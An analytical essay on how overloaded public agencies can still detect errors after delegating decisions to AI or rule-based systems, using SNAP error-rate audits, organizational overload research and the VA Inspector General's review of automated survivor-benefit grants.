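# Delegating to AI under overload: can institutions still catch its errors?

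## What does it mean for an institution to check an AI?

A benefits office takes in claims for public assistance, works out whether each household qualifies and for how much, and pays. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims a month but has the staff to decide only 8,000 of them properly, so its backlog grows by 2,000 claims a month. This is *overload*, a lasting state in which work arrives faster than an institution can do it to its own standard. The office can hire more staff, let people wait, take less care over each claim, or hand some of the work to a machine.

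*Delegation* means giving a system a task or judgment that a person used to carry out, while a person or institution stays responsible for the result. The system might be a language model that reads payslips or a simple set of coded rules. Either way, an office that delegates payment decisions is still responsible for wrong payments, so it needs a way to find them. *Checking* is any activity that can reveal an error in a system's output, such as reading one case, auditing a sample or hearing an appeal.

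Checking also takes staff time, which the office lacks. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes this problem in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food. The states that run the program do not have enough staff to double-check every detail of every case. In one state, experienced caseworkers needed a little under five minutes per case to check the income entries alone. At five minutes each, checking income on 10,000 claims a month would take about 833 hours, or five full-time workers, and checking rent and household size would take more time.

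### Three layers of checking

An institution can review individual cases. In SNAP, a second worker may look over a claim after the caseworker decides it and before the money goes out, and send it back if something is wrong. This can stop an error before it affects anyone.

An institution can also audit a sample of cases, examining them closely to infer how well the rest were handled. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, compares ways of selecting cases for review. Reviewing every case may suit an agency with few cases but is impractical at high volume. Random sampling is more efficient, though reviewers may spend much of their time on cases with no problems. Picking cases by known warning signs avoids that waste but may miss problems that nobody has thought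 to look for.

Claimants who appeal, courts, independent auditors and journalists can also challenge decisions from outside the institution. These challenges usually come after the decision has taken effect, and they depend on somebody noticing a problem. ACUS cautions agencies against judging quality by appeals alone, because appealed cases may not be representative. For example, households have a reason to complain when they receive too little but not when they receive too much, and they cannot contest a misreading of their rent that they never learn about.

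### Counting the errors that escape

A short formula relates these activities to the harm that gets through. Let N be the number of cases and e the system's error rate. *Coverage*, c, is the share of outputs that anyone checks. The *detection rate*, d, is the chance that a check finds an error that is there. An *escaped error* is one that passes every check inside the institution and takes effect. The system makes N × e errors, a fraction c of them fall in cases that somebody checks, and the checker finds a fraction d of those. So:

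escaped errors = N × e × (1 − c × d)

errors the institution sees = N × e × c × d

The formula assumes that checks land on good and bad cases alike, and that staff correct whatever they find. Here it is for the office with 10,000 claims a month and a detection rate of 60%:

| | Errors made | Errors seen | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate 5%, all cases checked | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Error rate 2%, 1% of cases checked | 200 | 1.2 | 198.8 |
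| Error rate 4%, 1% of cases checked | 400 | 2.4 | 397.6 |

Between the first row and the second, the system improves and the office cuts its checking to match. The system makes 60% fewer errors, but the office catches a much smaller share of them, so almost exactly as many reach the public as before. Both changes reduce the number of errors the office finds, which falls by more than 99%, from 300 a month to about one. A manager who watches only that number will think things are going very well.

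In the third row the system has got worse, perhaps because the rules changed or because a new kind of claimant turned up. Escaped errors have doubled. The monthly count of errors seen has gone from about one to about two, and chance alone moves it that much. With a 2% error rate, roughly a third of months would turn up two or more errors anyway; with a 4% rate, nearly a third would turn up one or none. Had the office still been checking every case, the count would have jumped from 120 to 240, and somebody would have asked why. (How large a sample an office needs is a separate matter.)

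A single value of e also hides differences between tasks. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, tested models on several kinds of office work. One model scored 0.927 across all the tasks but 0.319 on reconciling accounts. An institution that knew only the average would spread its checks evenly and miss most of the errors. The paper also treats the share of output that a person must still inspect as more commercially relevant than accuracy, which makes sense for a firm that hopes to save labor.

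Directing checks at likely errors can work better than the formula's even spread. Chohlas-Wood simulates a language model that reads every SNAP case file and flags specific discrepancies for a human reviewer. The simulation assumes that the model has an 80% chance of flagging any error visible in the file and that the reviewer has an 80% chance of getting a flagged error corrected. Together they fix 64% of visible errors if the reviewer works through every flag. The model can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, because the file holds no trace of it. Under the study's main assumptions, reviewing cases by risk score alone costs about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags. Nobody has yet shown that a deployed system reaches the assumed 80% rates.

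### Correcting errors and knowing how many there are

An office can fix every mistake it finds and still not know how many it makes. It knows N and c and can count the errors it finds, but it cannot work out the error rate e from that count, because dividing errors found by cases checked gives e × d, where d is the share of errors that checkers catch. In the second row of the table, the office checks 100 cases and finds 1.2 errors on average, an apparent error rate of 1.2%. That result fits a system with a 2% error rate and checkers who catch 60% of errors just as well as a system with a 12% error rate and checkers who catch 10%.

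The choice of review standard can greatly change the measured error rate. *One note in three* (2026) examined clinical notes written by three AI medical scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the record. The share of notes flagged as faulty rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed.

Measuring the error rate in SNAP takes a large audit that corrects few of the program's errors. According to *SNAP Quality Control*, from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), states together review about 50,000 sampled cases a year, interviewing households and verifying their circumstances, and the department re-reviews about half of those. The second review checks d. States must correct the errors they find, but the sample covers only a small share of a program that has served more than 45 million people a month. The audit mainly produces an estimate of the national payment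 error rate, which USDA (2026) put at 10.62% for fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. ACUS makes the same distinction for agencies in general, describing quality assurance systems as "not primarily concerned with error correction in individual cases".

Conversely, a reviewer who repairs each faulty claim but keeps no record corrects errors without adding to anyone's knowledge of the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who overrides a wrong AI reading and also reports the pattern to whoever oversees the system as a whole. Without that report, the override would help one patient but give the hospital no reason to look at the others.

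An institution can lose track of its error rate without cutting the coverage of its reviews, and without using AI. In fiscal 2013 SNAP, the largest food assistance program in the United States, reported a payment error rate of 3.2%, the lowest in its history. States could earn bonuses for low rates and face penalties for high ones. In September 2015 the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that in all eight states it visited, private consultants or state review committees had found ways to mitigate the errors reviewers found instead of reporting them. It concluded that the process understated the true rate. The agency that runs SNAP objected that the auditors had not documented other reasons for the improvement, but the auditors rejected the objection. USDA had by then begun its own inquiry. According to its *SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2018), it suspended error-rate reporting for fiscal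 2015 and 2016 and found data problems that needed correction in 42 states. The next published rate, for fiscal 2017, was 6.3%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Congress had meanwhile lowered the amount above which an error counts from $50 to $37. But SNAP still went two years without a national error rate, after some years of publishing one that was too low.

An audit also finds only the kinds of error it is designed to count. The SNAP payment error rate leaves out application denials, according to the American Public Human Services Association's *10 Things to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026). States sample denied, suspended and terminated cases separately and compute a separate rate for them, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control Annual Report FY 2022*. If a state installed a system that wrongly turned away eligible families, those errors would not change its payment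 error rate.

### Why "human in the loop" does not settle the matter

Laws and company policies promise a "human in the loop" but rarely mention coverage or detection rates. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define this as a person involved in one particular decision made with an algorithm, and they note that their definition does not require the person to be effective. Catching errors is only one of the roles they list. Others include bearing responsibility, slowing the process down, and being a "warm body".

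*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which attempts formal definitions, reaches a similar conclusion. It counts a person as in the loop if an output cannot take effect until that person signs it off, "however routine" the signature may be. In the formula, a compulsory signature sets c, the share of cases reviewed, at 100% but does not determine d, the detection rate. A clerk who approves 10,000 claims at five seconds each finishes in about fourteen hours. If that clerk catches 0.6% of the errors, about 199 out of 200 escape, the same result as with a 1% sample and a 60% detection rate, even though the records show that a human reviewed every case.

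Some definitions of "human in the loop" do not specify what share of decisions a person must check. The European Union's expert group on AI, in guidelines that *Human Agency and Oversight* quotes, defined the phrase as the *capability* for a person to intervene in every decision cycle, and added that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable". A person can have that capability without reviewing any decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the confusion to three traditions that now share the phrase. In aviation the human prevents harm, in debates over autonomous weapons the human authorizes an action, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback for training. Someone who labels data for next year's model is in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but does not check any decision that takes effect today.

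Writers on oversight often also distinguish a person *on* the loop, who monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, from a person *over* the loop, who sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that approval of each decision becomes rubber-stamping as volume rises, while review of aggregate performance detects harm to individuals late. It recommends combining the two according to the stakes, with case-by-case approval kept for large sums and vulnerable people.

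The law mostly does not specify these numbers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 40 such policies and concluded that they assume, without examination, that people can provide the oversight required, when the evidence suggests they cannot. The EU's AI Act goes further than most by requiring that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and that the organizations using those systems assign the job to staff with competence, training and authority. These duties were postponed and start to apply in December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the Act does not specify how staff will stay competent once AI does the routine work. In their view, showing reviewers in a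 process diagram is not evidence that anyone would recognize an error.

In *Humanwashing*, a title coined by analogy with greenwashing, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) suggest testing any claim of human oversight by asking what effect the human has on the decisions and whether anyone has shown it. An office that could state what share of the AI's decisions it checks, and what share of the errors in them it catches, would have most of an answer.

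### What "in step" could mean

Whether the ability to notice errors shrinks in step with delegation depends on what "in step" means. People who agree that checking declines may have quite different curves in mind. Suppose c × d, the share of a system's errors that the institution catches, is 60% when the benefits office first delegates a few of its claims.

The share of errors the office catches might fall in proportion to the share of claims people still handle. It would catch 30% of the errors with half the claims delegated, and 6% with nine-tenths delegated. We would expect roughly this pattern if checking is a by-product of doing the work, because each claim a person no longer handles is one fewer chance to spot something odd.

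The catch rate might fall more slowly, because staff who no longer decide claims have time to check them. It might still be 50% when half the work has gone to the machine. It could even rise. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022), AI tools may let agencies whose staff can review only a small sample continuously evaluate every decision. That would raise coverage, but the effect on the catch rate would depend on how good the tools were at finding errors.

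The catch rate might instead hold near 60% for a long time and then collapse. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives one reason to take this possibility seriously. In its model, a worker weighs the effort of checking against the benefit, and a tiny difference in how well the worker can check is enough to change the best choice from checking to not checking at all.

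These patterns call for different precautions. If checking declines in proportion to the share of claims delegated, an office can measure its catch rate during a small trial and extrapolate to decide where to stop. If there is a threshold, the same trial on a tenth of the claims would show no problem, and neither would any later expansion until one crossed the threshold.

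## What do organizations do when work outgrows their capacity?

The benefits office that receives 10,000 claims a month but can properly decide only 8,000 has to do something about the other 2,000. Psychologists, organization theorists and political scientists were studying this problem long before language models could process claims. Their work shows how overload affects checking without AI, which is the fair baseline for judging an office that delegates to AI.

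### Seven responses to overload

In 1960 the psychologist James G. Miller listed seven responses to what he called information input overload. He thought they were much the same at every scale, because nerve cells, people and larger systems showed similar performance curves as their input rose. The list fits the work of deciding claims, and it fits equally well the work of checking decisions once an AI makes them:

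| Response | Deciding claims | Checking an AI's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Some claims never get an answer | Some decisions take effect with no check |
| Error | Staff misread documents | Reviewers pass wrong decisions |
| Queuing | Claims wait | Decisions wait for sign-off |
| Filtering | Urgent claims go first | Reviewers read only large or flagged payments |
| Approximation | Staff estimate income instead of adding it up | Reviewers skim a summary instead of the file |
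| Multiple channels | Extra staff, contractors or a machine share the work | Extra reviewers or a second AI share the work |
| Escape | The office stops taking claims for a while | The office abolishes the review |

Handing claims to a machine adds a channel, but machines can also support other responses to overload. Software can filter claims by ranking them by urgency, and a model can approximate a case file by condensing it into a paragraph. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) quotes a later version of Miller's list that includes chunking, or resolving items in groups instead of one at a time. A coded rule does this on a large scale, so a mistake in the rule is repeated in every claim it is applied to.

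An extra channel for deciding claims does not increase the capacity to review them. If a machine decides 5,000 claims a month and staff must review each one, the overload may move to the reviewers, who can respond in the same seven ways. Omission lowers coverage, while error and approximation lower the detection rate. Queuing protects both, but claimants notice delays and complain, whereas they rarely notice a skipped check.

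Jay Galbraith, in *Organization Design: An Information Processing View* (1974), explained why overload tends to fall on managers. An organization handles predictable work with rules and passes exceptions up to managers. The more uncertain the work, the more exceptions there are, until the managers can't keep up. Galbraith gave four remedies: build in slack, such as longer deadlines or extra staff; split into self-contained units; invest in information systems; or let people settle problems across departments without going through the hierarchy. If an organization chooses none of these, he argued, it gets slack anyway, in the form of lower performance. An AI that decides routine claims and refers unusual ones to staff follows this design closely. It also leaves staff with mostly hard cases, so halving the number of claims they handle will not halve their work.

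Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) covers the other end of the hierarchy, where teachers, police officers and welfare workers have more cases than they can manage and wide discretion over how to handle them. They ration their effort by making people wait, favoring clients who are likely to succeed and falling back on routines. One routine is rubber-stamping, or adopting someone else's judgment to save time. Lipsky also argued that demand for public services grows to meet the supply. If an AI cleared the benefits backlog, people put off by the long wait might start to apply. Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach (2024), in *Bureaucratic Overload and Policy Triage*, object that researchers in this tradition assume officials are always overloaded, and so do not examine what changes as overload gets worse.

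### How the standard drifts down

Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, modeled what happens over months when employees ration their effort. They fitted a simulation to a consumer-lending center at a major British bank, using interviews, observation and the bank's records. The simulation's main variables are work pressure (the capacity the center needs divided by the capacity it has), the time employees spend on each order, and the time they think an order should get (the "desired time per order").

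When orders outrun capacity, work pressure rises above 1. Employees respond by working longer hours and by spending less time on each order. Both responses bring the pressure back down, so each forms a balancing loop. But the norm then moves toward whatever people have been doing:

time per order = desired time per order × an effect that falls as work pressure rises

change in desired time per order = (time per order − desired time per order) ÷ adjustment time

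At the lending center, the norm fell when people hurried but hardly recovered when they had time to spare. Temporary shortages of capacity therefore lowered it permanently.

Suppose the benefits office has 4,000 staff hours a month and a norm of 30 minutes per claim, enough for 8,000 claims. When 10,000 arrive, work pressure is 1.25, and staff cope by spending 24 minutes on each. If the norm moves a third of the way toward actual practice every quarter, within a year it falls to about 25 minutes and work pressure to about 1.05. Staff still spend 24 minutes on each claim but no longer feel very rushed, because that is now roughly what they think a claim deserves. If the number of claims then drops back to 8,000, the office will seem to need only about 3,400 of its 4,000 hours, and a manager looking for savings may cut the rest.

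The equations don't determine which six minutes staff cut. The cut could easily lower the detection rate, because claimants would complain if staff stopped sending out payments but would not know if staff stopped comparing payslips with bank statements. That effect on detection is an inference, since Oliva and Sterman modeled time and service quality, not the detection of errors.

### How a backlog tips into collapse

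Rudolph and Repenning modeled a much faster process. They started from disasters such as the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people after a run of ordinary disruptions, including a diverted flight, a drifting cloud and garbled radio messages. Their central variable is the stock of pending interruptions. An interruption is an unexpected demand that stops people from finishing something else, and the model covers only interruptions that people know how to handle. In simplified form:

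change in pending interruptions = arrival rate − resolution rate

stress = (pending interruptions ÷ desired resolution time) ÷ normal resolution rate

resolution rate = normal resolution rate × effect of stress

If people normally resolve ten interruptions a minute and aim to resolve each one within a minute, ten pending interruptions give a stress level of 1. As stress rises, performance follows an upside-down U. Some pressure makes people faster, but too much makes them lose track of what is pending, fixate on one reading of the situation and make mistakes.

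On the rising side of that curve, a larger stock raises stress, which makes people speed up, and the stock shrinks again. This is a balancing loop. On the falling side, more stress slows people down, which enlarges the stock and raises stress further, so the loop reinforces itself.

For any steady arrival rate below the maximum that people can handle, there are two stress levels at which they resolve interruptions exactly as fast as new ones arrive. Around the lower level, small disturbances die out. The higher level is the tipping point. Call it s*. Collapse begins when

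pending interruptions > s* × normal resolution rate × desired resolution time

Beyond that point, people fall further behind even if arrivals have returned to normal. In two simulations of a one-minute surge, the organization recovered when arrivals rose by 100% but collapsed when they rose by 120%.

The margin of safety depends on spare capacity. As the average arrival rate approaches the most that people can handle, the two stress levels move closer together until the slightest disturbance can cause collapse. The margin also depends on how much the arrival rate varies. Rudolph and Repenning ran two simulations with the same average arrival rate but twice the variation in one of them. Only the more variable one ended in collapse, after people had coped for more than fifty minutes. At the lowest variability they tested, simulated organizations survived for between 78 and 15,000 minutes. Coping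 for a year therefore doesn't show that an office has spare capacity.

An overloaded organization can step back to rethink, but that takes time and enlarges the backlog. Learning to use a new AI system would presumably do the same, which is a reason to delegate before a crisis rather than during one. Reducing the inflow of work is safer. Rudolph and Repenning cite an overloaded aircraft carrier whose crew sent one waiting plane to an airstrip ashore. That plane ran out of fuel on the way and its pilots ejected, at a cost of at least $38 million, but the remaining planes landed safely.

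The tipping model's relevance to a benefits office is doubtful. Its curve comes from experiments that gave electric shocks to mice, and critics dispute whether it holds elsewhere. Rudolph and Repenning defend the curve for tasks that people must finish within minutes or a few hours, but acknowledge that studies of overload lasting weeks or months often fail to find it. The slow drift at the lending center is probably a better guide to benefits claims than the tipping model, which seems better suited to a control room or an emergency ward.

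The model also assumes that people discover errors immediately, so a mishandled interruption stays pending until somebody gets it right. In a benefits office, a wrong decision closes the claim and shrinks the backlog just as a correct one would, so an office doing hasty work can appear to be recovering. Some of the errors return months later as appeals.

### Which duties agencies neglect

Government agencies more often keep up some duties and neglect others, which some political scientists call *policy triage*. In the *Conclusion* to their book *Triage Bureaucracy*, Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025) attribute the pressure on agencies to legislation. In the six countries they studied, the average stock of environmental policies grew by 662% between 1976 and 2020 and the stock of social policies by 28.3%, while administrative resources stayed flat at best.

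In *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage*, Zink, Knill and Steinebach (2024) compared how 16 national agencies in Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy and the UK cope with overload. They drew on 140 interviews, 41 with agency staff and 99 with outsiders such as local administrations, and checked these against official reports and press coverage. They rated each agency on how often it sacrificed one task for another and how serious the sacrifice was. Putting off research or consultation counted as minor, while abandoning on-site inspections or approving benefits without the required examination counted as serious.

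Seven agencies showed little triage, five a moderate amount and four a great deal. Payments Denmark, which pays pensions and other benefits, postponed only refinements such as simplifying its online service. England's Environment Agency, by contrast, made triage official policy. According to a leaked briefing, the agency was to put less effort into low-risk incidents and more into regulation that brings in fees. One officer said nobody would inspect a site "unless there were dead fish floating everywhere". An interviewee at ISPRA, Italy's environmental research institute, estimated that it neglected about 40% of its tasks.

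Three conditions went with low triage:

- Politicians could not easily shift the blame for failures onto the agency.
- The agency could get more money or staff when its duties grew.
- Its own people were willing and able to absorb extra work, for example by moving between units or putting in longer hours.

All seven low-triage agencies scored high on all three conditions. Three of the four high-triage agencies scored low on all three, and the fourth, ISPRA, scored slightly higher only on absorbing extra work. The conditions closely match the level of triage, but much of the evidence for both came from the same interviews, and Zink and colleagues describe their approach as exploratory. Looking only at national agencies also makes some countries look better than they are. All four Danish agencies in the sample showed little triage, yet *Denmark*, by Knill, Steinebach and Zink, describes local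 environmental authorities there that postpone or selectively neglect tasks.

Kaplaner and colleagues studied a case in the United States that was closer to an experiment. The Acid Rain Program, which limited emissions from power plants, started in 1995 with the largest polluters. These were concentrated in six of the ten regions of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the other four took on the work only when the program expanded in 2000. The researchers followed 4,338 sites from 1990 to 2001 and compared how inspections changed in regions with and without the new duties, leaving out inspections that served only the new program. In regions with new duties, inspectors visited plants outside the program less often because they had more to do elsewhere, whether or not those plants had become cleaner. The result held when the researchers allowed for states taking over inspections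 and for better monitoring technology. The published version, *Administrative Overload and Policy Triage* (2025), adds 28 interviews in Germany, Italy and Portugal, in which officials described similar trade-offs.

Eighteen democracies try to limit the number of rules by requiring a repeal for each new one. Knill and colleagues doubt that these requirements achieve much, because no outside body enforces them and American agencies have evaded theirs by combining several provisions into one rule. The researchers would rather make politicians accountable for how their policies work in practice and give agencies a say when ministries draft them.

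### Does checking go first?

One explanation for such cuts is that managers favor production over checking because the benefit of checking is hard to see. Repenning and Sterman (2001) describe this pattern in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, though they were writing about maintenance and process improvement in companies. If managers move an hour from maintenance to production, output rises today. Breakdowns and defects increase only later, and by then managers see workers falling behind and push them harder, which takes still more time from maintenance. *The Capability Trap* applies the same explanation outside manufacturing, including to the collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis.

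Auditing resembles maintenance in this respect. If the benefits office moves an hour from auditing to deciding claims, it makes two more decisions today. The errors the audit would have found come to light months later or not at all.

Some of the triage evidence supports this. England's Environment Agency cut monitoring that brought in no money and protected fee-earning work. Knill and colleagues found more triage in environmental agencies than in social ones, and they attribute the difference partly to voters noticing a missing benefit sooner than a missed inspection.

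But many overloaded agencies cut work other than checking. Germany's pension insurer stopped answering inquiries about personal pension accounts, although account holders are legally entitled to the information. Ireland's Department of Social Protection let people wait longer for decisions. ISPRA stopped research and specific investigations but kept comparing measurements with legal limits. In the Acid Rain case, the new duties included inspections and audits, so one kind of checking displaced another. Ireland's environmental regulator, whose site visits are compared with targets it agrees with its parent ministry, reported very little triage.

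These cases better support a narrower claim, that overloaded agencies tend to drop work that nobody outside will count, pay for or demand. Checking is often such work, but the Irish inspection targets suggest that it doesn't have to be. Such targets protect coverage, though inspectors can still meet them by shortening each visit.

### The case for delegating

An AI system in an overloaded office only has to improve on hurried staff whose decisions nobody checks, because the office can't give everyone a careful official who has half an hour for each claim.

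Suppose that hurried staff get 7% of claims wrong, that staff with a full 30 minutes get 4% wrong, and that the AI gets 6% wrong. Suppose also that a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on an AI decision has a 60% chance of catching an error, which may be generous for people under pressure. With 10,000 claims and 4,000 staff hours a month, the office might arrange its work in these ways:

| Arrangement | Errors made | Errors seen | Errors escaped |
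|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide all claims in a hurry, with no checks | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| AI decides half; staff decide the rest properly and check every AI decision | 500 | 180 | 320 |
| AI decides half; staff decide the rest properly; the office cuts the spare hours | 500 | 0 | 500 |

Delegation with checking fits within the existing hours, because deciding 5,000 claims takes 2,500 hours and checking the other 5,000 takes 1,250. It cuts escaped errors by more than half. Delegation without checking still reduces them by 200 a month.

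Without checking, however, a rule change that doubled the AI's error rate would raise escaped errors from 500 to 800, more than the office had before it bought the system. With checking, only 440 would escape, and staff would notice the increase.

There is some evidence that this kind of relief is real. Germany's Federal Employment Agency, one of the agencies with little triage, uses digital tools to cut routine work and free staff for tasks it can't yet automate. An interviewee told Zink and colleagues that the agency no longer put quantity before quality. The agency also had political backing and flexible staffing, so the improvement can't be credited to the software alone, and the study doesn't show whether staff spent any of the freed time on checking.

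Outsourcing is an older way of adding a channel, and its record is less encouraging. An official at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions recalled that contractors had held all the IT and knowledge, and "could run rings around us commercially". The department has since been bringing work back in-house. An Italian official said that outsourcing had pushed knowledge and skills out of the public administration. That leaves fewer people inside who can judge the contractors' work.

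Organizations will also face pressure to use any hours that an AI frees for purposes other than checking its work, such as absorbing budget cuts or serving the new applicants Lipsky would have predicted. How much of the time goes to checking therefore has to be established from actual cases, such as the automation of the veterans' and asylum backlogs.

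## What happened to checking when two government backlogs were automated?

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has faced repeated surges in claims over the past two decades. In 2010 it began to presume that military service had caused certain diseases linked to Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, which left it with 260,000 new and previously denied claims to decide. The PACT Act, a 2022 law on toxic exposures, brought more. Thomas (2026), chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, told Congress in *VA Disability Benefits* that VA has since reduced its backlog but may face further surges.

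### How VA automated death benefits

When a veteran dies of an injury or illness caused by military service, VA pays the surviving spouse, children or parents a monthly benefit. In May 2020 it began phasing in a system that can grant these claims without human involvement. The system scans documents such as the death certificate and the application, extracts data and applies rules that VA staff wrote. It is not a language model. If a claim meets every rule, the system writes the decision, authorizes the payment and generates a letter to the survivor. It sends claims it can't grant to staff, so it never denies a claim itself.

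In the traditional process, some people gather the evidence for a claim and others weigh it and decide. VA does not let the same employee both implement a decision and authorize it, so at least two people see each claim before any money goes out. Nobody sees an automated grant before it is paid, and VA relies instead on quality reviews, in which staff compare finished cases with a checklist.

### What the inspectors found in 160 decisions

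The VA Office of Inspector General tested this arrangement in its *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), which covers the 12 months from September 2023 through August 2024, when the system granted 8,488 claims. Early testing had suggested that claims involving high blood pressure were more prone to error, so the inspectors oversampled them, drawing 80 of the 1,003 grants that listed high blood pressure as a cause of death and 80 of the 7,485 others. They weighted the results so that each blood-pressure case represented about 13 decisions and each of the others about 94. They estimated that about 8,119 of the 8,488 decisions fell within the review's scope.

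| Problem | Cases in the sample (of 160) | Best estimate for all grants | Figure in the inspectors' main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | 8,119 | at least 8,000 |
| Decision lacked the required long explanation | 159 | 8,107 | at least 7,900 |
| Letter left out findings in the survivor's favor | 145 | 7,166 | at least 7,000 |
| Internal summary sheet was in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 | about 6,500 |
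| Survivor was paid wrongly | 9 | 418 | at least 190 |

The "at least" figures are cautious, which matters little for most of the problems but a great deal for improper payments. The inspectors reported that at least 2% of grants led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million, but these are the low ends of wide ranges. Their best single estimates were about 5% of grants and $6.7 million, which they kept out of the main text because nine cases are too few to support a precise number. The 90% confidence interval for the number of improper payments runs from 124 to 713.

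Some of these payments went to survivors of veterans whose deaths were unrelated to military service. In other cases the system set the wrong start date, left out money for a caregiver, or did not verify that the claimant was eligible. The total includes both underpayments and overpayments.

Nearly all of the decisions were deficient, but the inspectors also found that the evidence supported most of the grants. The most common defects were in what VA told the survivors. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence and omitted other documents, such as those that proved a marriage. Letters had a section for factual findings, but it typically referred to a generic attachment about the law. Federal law requires VA to tell claimants about findings in their favor, and those findings bind later decision-makers unless there is a clear and unmistakable error. If a widow doesn't know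 that VA has already accepted her marriage as valid, she can't hold the department to that finding in a later dispute.

Other defects mattered less. Staff who decided claims by hand often skipped the long explanation too, and VA dropped the requirement in March 2025, the month the inspectors first presented their findings. The inspectors' review shows what VA's checks were missing, but it can't show whether automation made decisions better or worse, because they drew no matching sample of claims decided by staff.

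### A checklist that did not ask

VA used one checklist for claims that staff decided and another for automated claims. The traditional checklist covers whether the decision contains a complete summary of the evidence, whether staff developed and researched the claim properly, and whether the decision was appropriate overall. The automated one covers whether the system extracted data wrongly, departed from its programmed requirements or granted a claim it should not have. It doesn't cover the findings required in a letter, the details of the evidence list, the explanation or the summary sheet.

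A reviewer who followed the automated checklist perfectly would therefore have passed a letter that broke the law. The detection rate for that kind of error was close to zero, and reviewing 100% of decisions instead of 1% would not have raised it. But a system with fixed rules repeats its mistakes, and all 160 decisions in the sample failed the evidence requirement, so one reviewer checking a single decision against the full set of legal requirements would probably have found the problem.

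Wrong payments are harder to find. They depend on the facts of a particular case, such as whether a couple had divorced, so most automated grants don't contain one. Finding them depends on the number of cases checked as well as the questions on the form.

Besides the checklist, VA staff review a sample after each change to the system and carry out targeted reviews when they spot a trend. Neither type of review led to any recommendations for improving the automation during the 12 months that the inspectors studied.

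An analyst had noticed the missing evidence in April 2020 and reported through VA's defect-tracking system that automated decisions were listing only the death certificate. The responsible office concluded that this was acceptable, because the letter would mention the application and the decision would mention the death certificate. It closed the report the same month. The inspectors disagreed, since the letters lacked the form names and dates that VA's manual required. They also reviewed 20 decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors. VA had caught the error in 2020, but its response failed to fix it.

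### VA's reply and what Congress knew

VA accepted part of the criticism. Staff in the responsible office had agreed with the errors the inspectors identified, but VA stated in its formal response that automated death decisions "comply with all legal requirements". It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favorable findings and does not specify whether they belong in the decision or in the letter. VA also questioned how the inspectors determined that blood-pressure claims were more error-prone. The inspectors replied that they had made no such finding and had only used an early suspicion to design the sample. VA promised to fix the letters and decisions by the end of October 2026, after it moves to a new platform.

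VA agreed to revise the checklist but insisted that it would never match the one for staff decisions, which is used to look for "human variance" that fixed rules do not have. This is partly right, because two clerks may read the same file differently, while the same rules applied to the same data always give the same result. But reviewers still need to check whether that result is lawful.

The PACT Act required VA to send Congress a plan for modernizing its claims technology. The plan had to describe how VA would incorporate several principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that claims processors should keep making the decisions to grant benefits. VA submitted the plan in March 2023 and a supplement in December 2024. It did not disclose in either document that it was already granting some death benefits with no person involved at any stage.

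A week before the Act became law, VA's lawyers had advised that "should" expresses an aspiration and that the Act would not stop the department from paying certain survivors automatically. VA added that it had been automating a related death benefit since 2014, using a process that Congress later wrote into law. This reading of the statute may be sound, but the lawyers also thought VA had to describe how it intended to incorporate the principles. The inspectors found that VA had not done so for death benefits, so Congress didn't know about the arrangement and could hardly question it.

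### From fixed rules to generative AI

Death benefits are a small part of VA's work. Most of its claims are for disability compensation, where the pressure to clear the backlog has also drawn complaints. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) described a trail of denials, inaccurate decisions and long appeals. In November, Hogan (2026) reported for the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, that VA employees blamed an automated tool, designed to speed up claims review, for mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Employees who use a tool every day are well placed to say what goes wrong with it, but not how often. And because VA was hurrying and automating at the same time, a wrong decision doesn't by itself show which caused it.

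Official accuracy rates for disability claims also need careful reading, because a single claim can list several conditions. An agency can truthfully report either the share of conditions it decided correctly (issue-level accuracy) or the share of claims with no mistakes (claim-level accuracy). If staff decide each condition correctly 95% of the time and mistakes are independent, a veteran's claim listing five conditions has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of being entirely correct. If mistakes cluster in a few difficult claims, claim-level accuracy will be higher, but it can't exceed issue-level accuracy when every claim lists the same number of conditions.

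VA now plans to go beyond fixed rules and use generative AI for document intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication" of disability claims, according to Thomas. It listed 367 uses of AI across the department in December 2025, up from 40 in 2023. Thomas warned that even the designers of such systems may not fully understand how they produce their outputs, which could limit VA's ability to detect errors.

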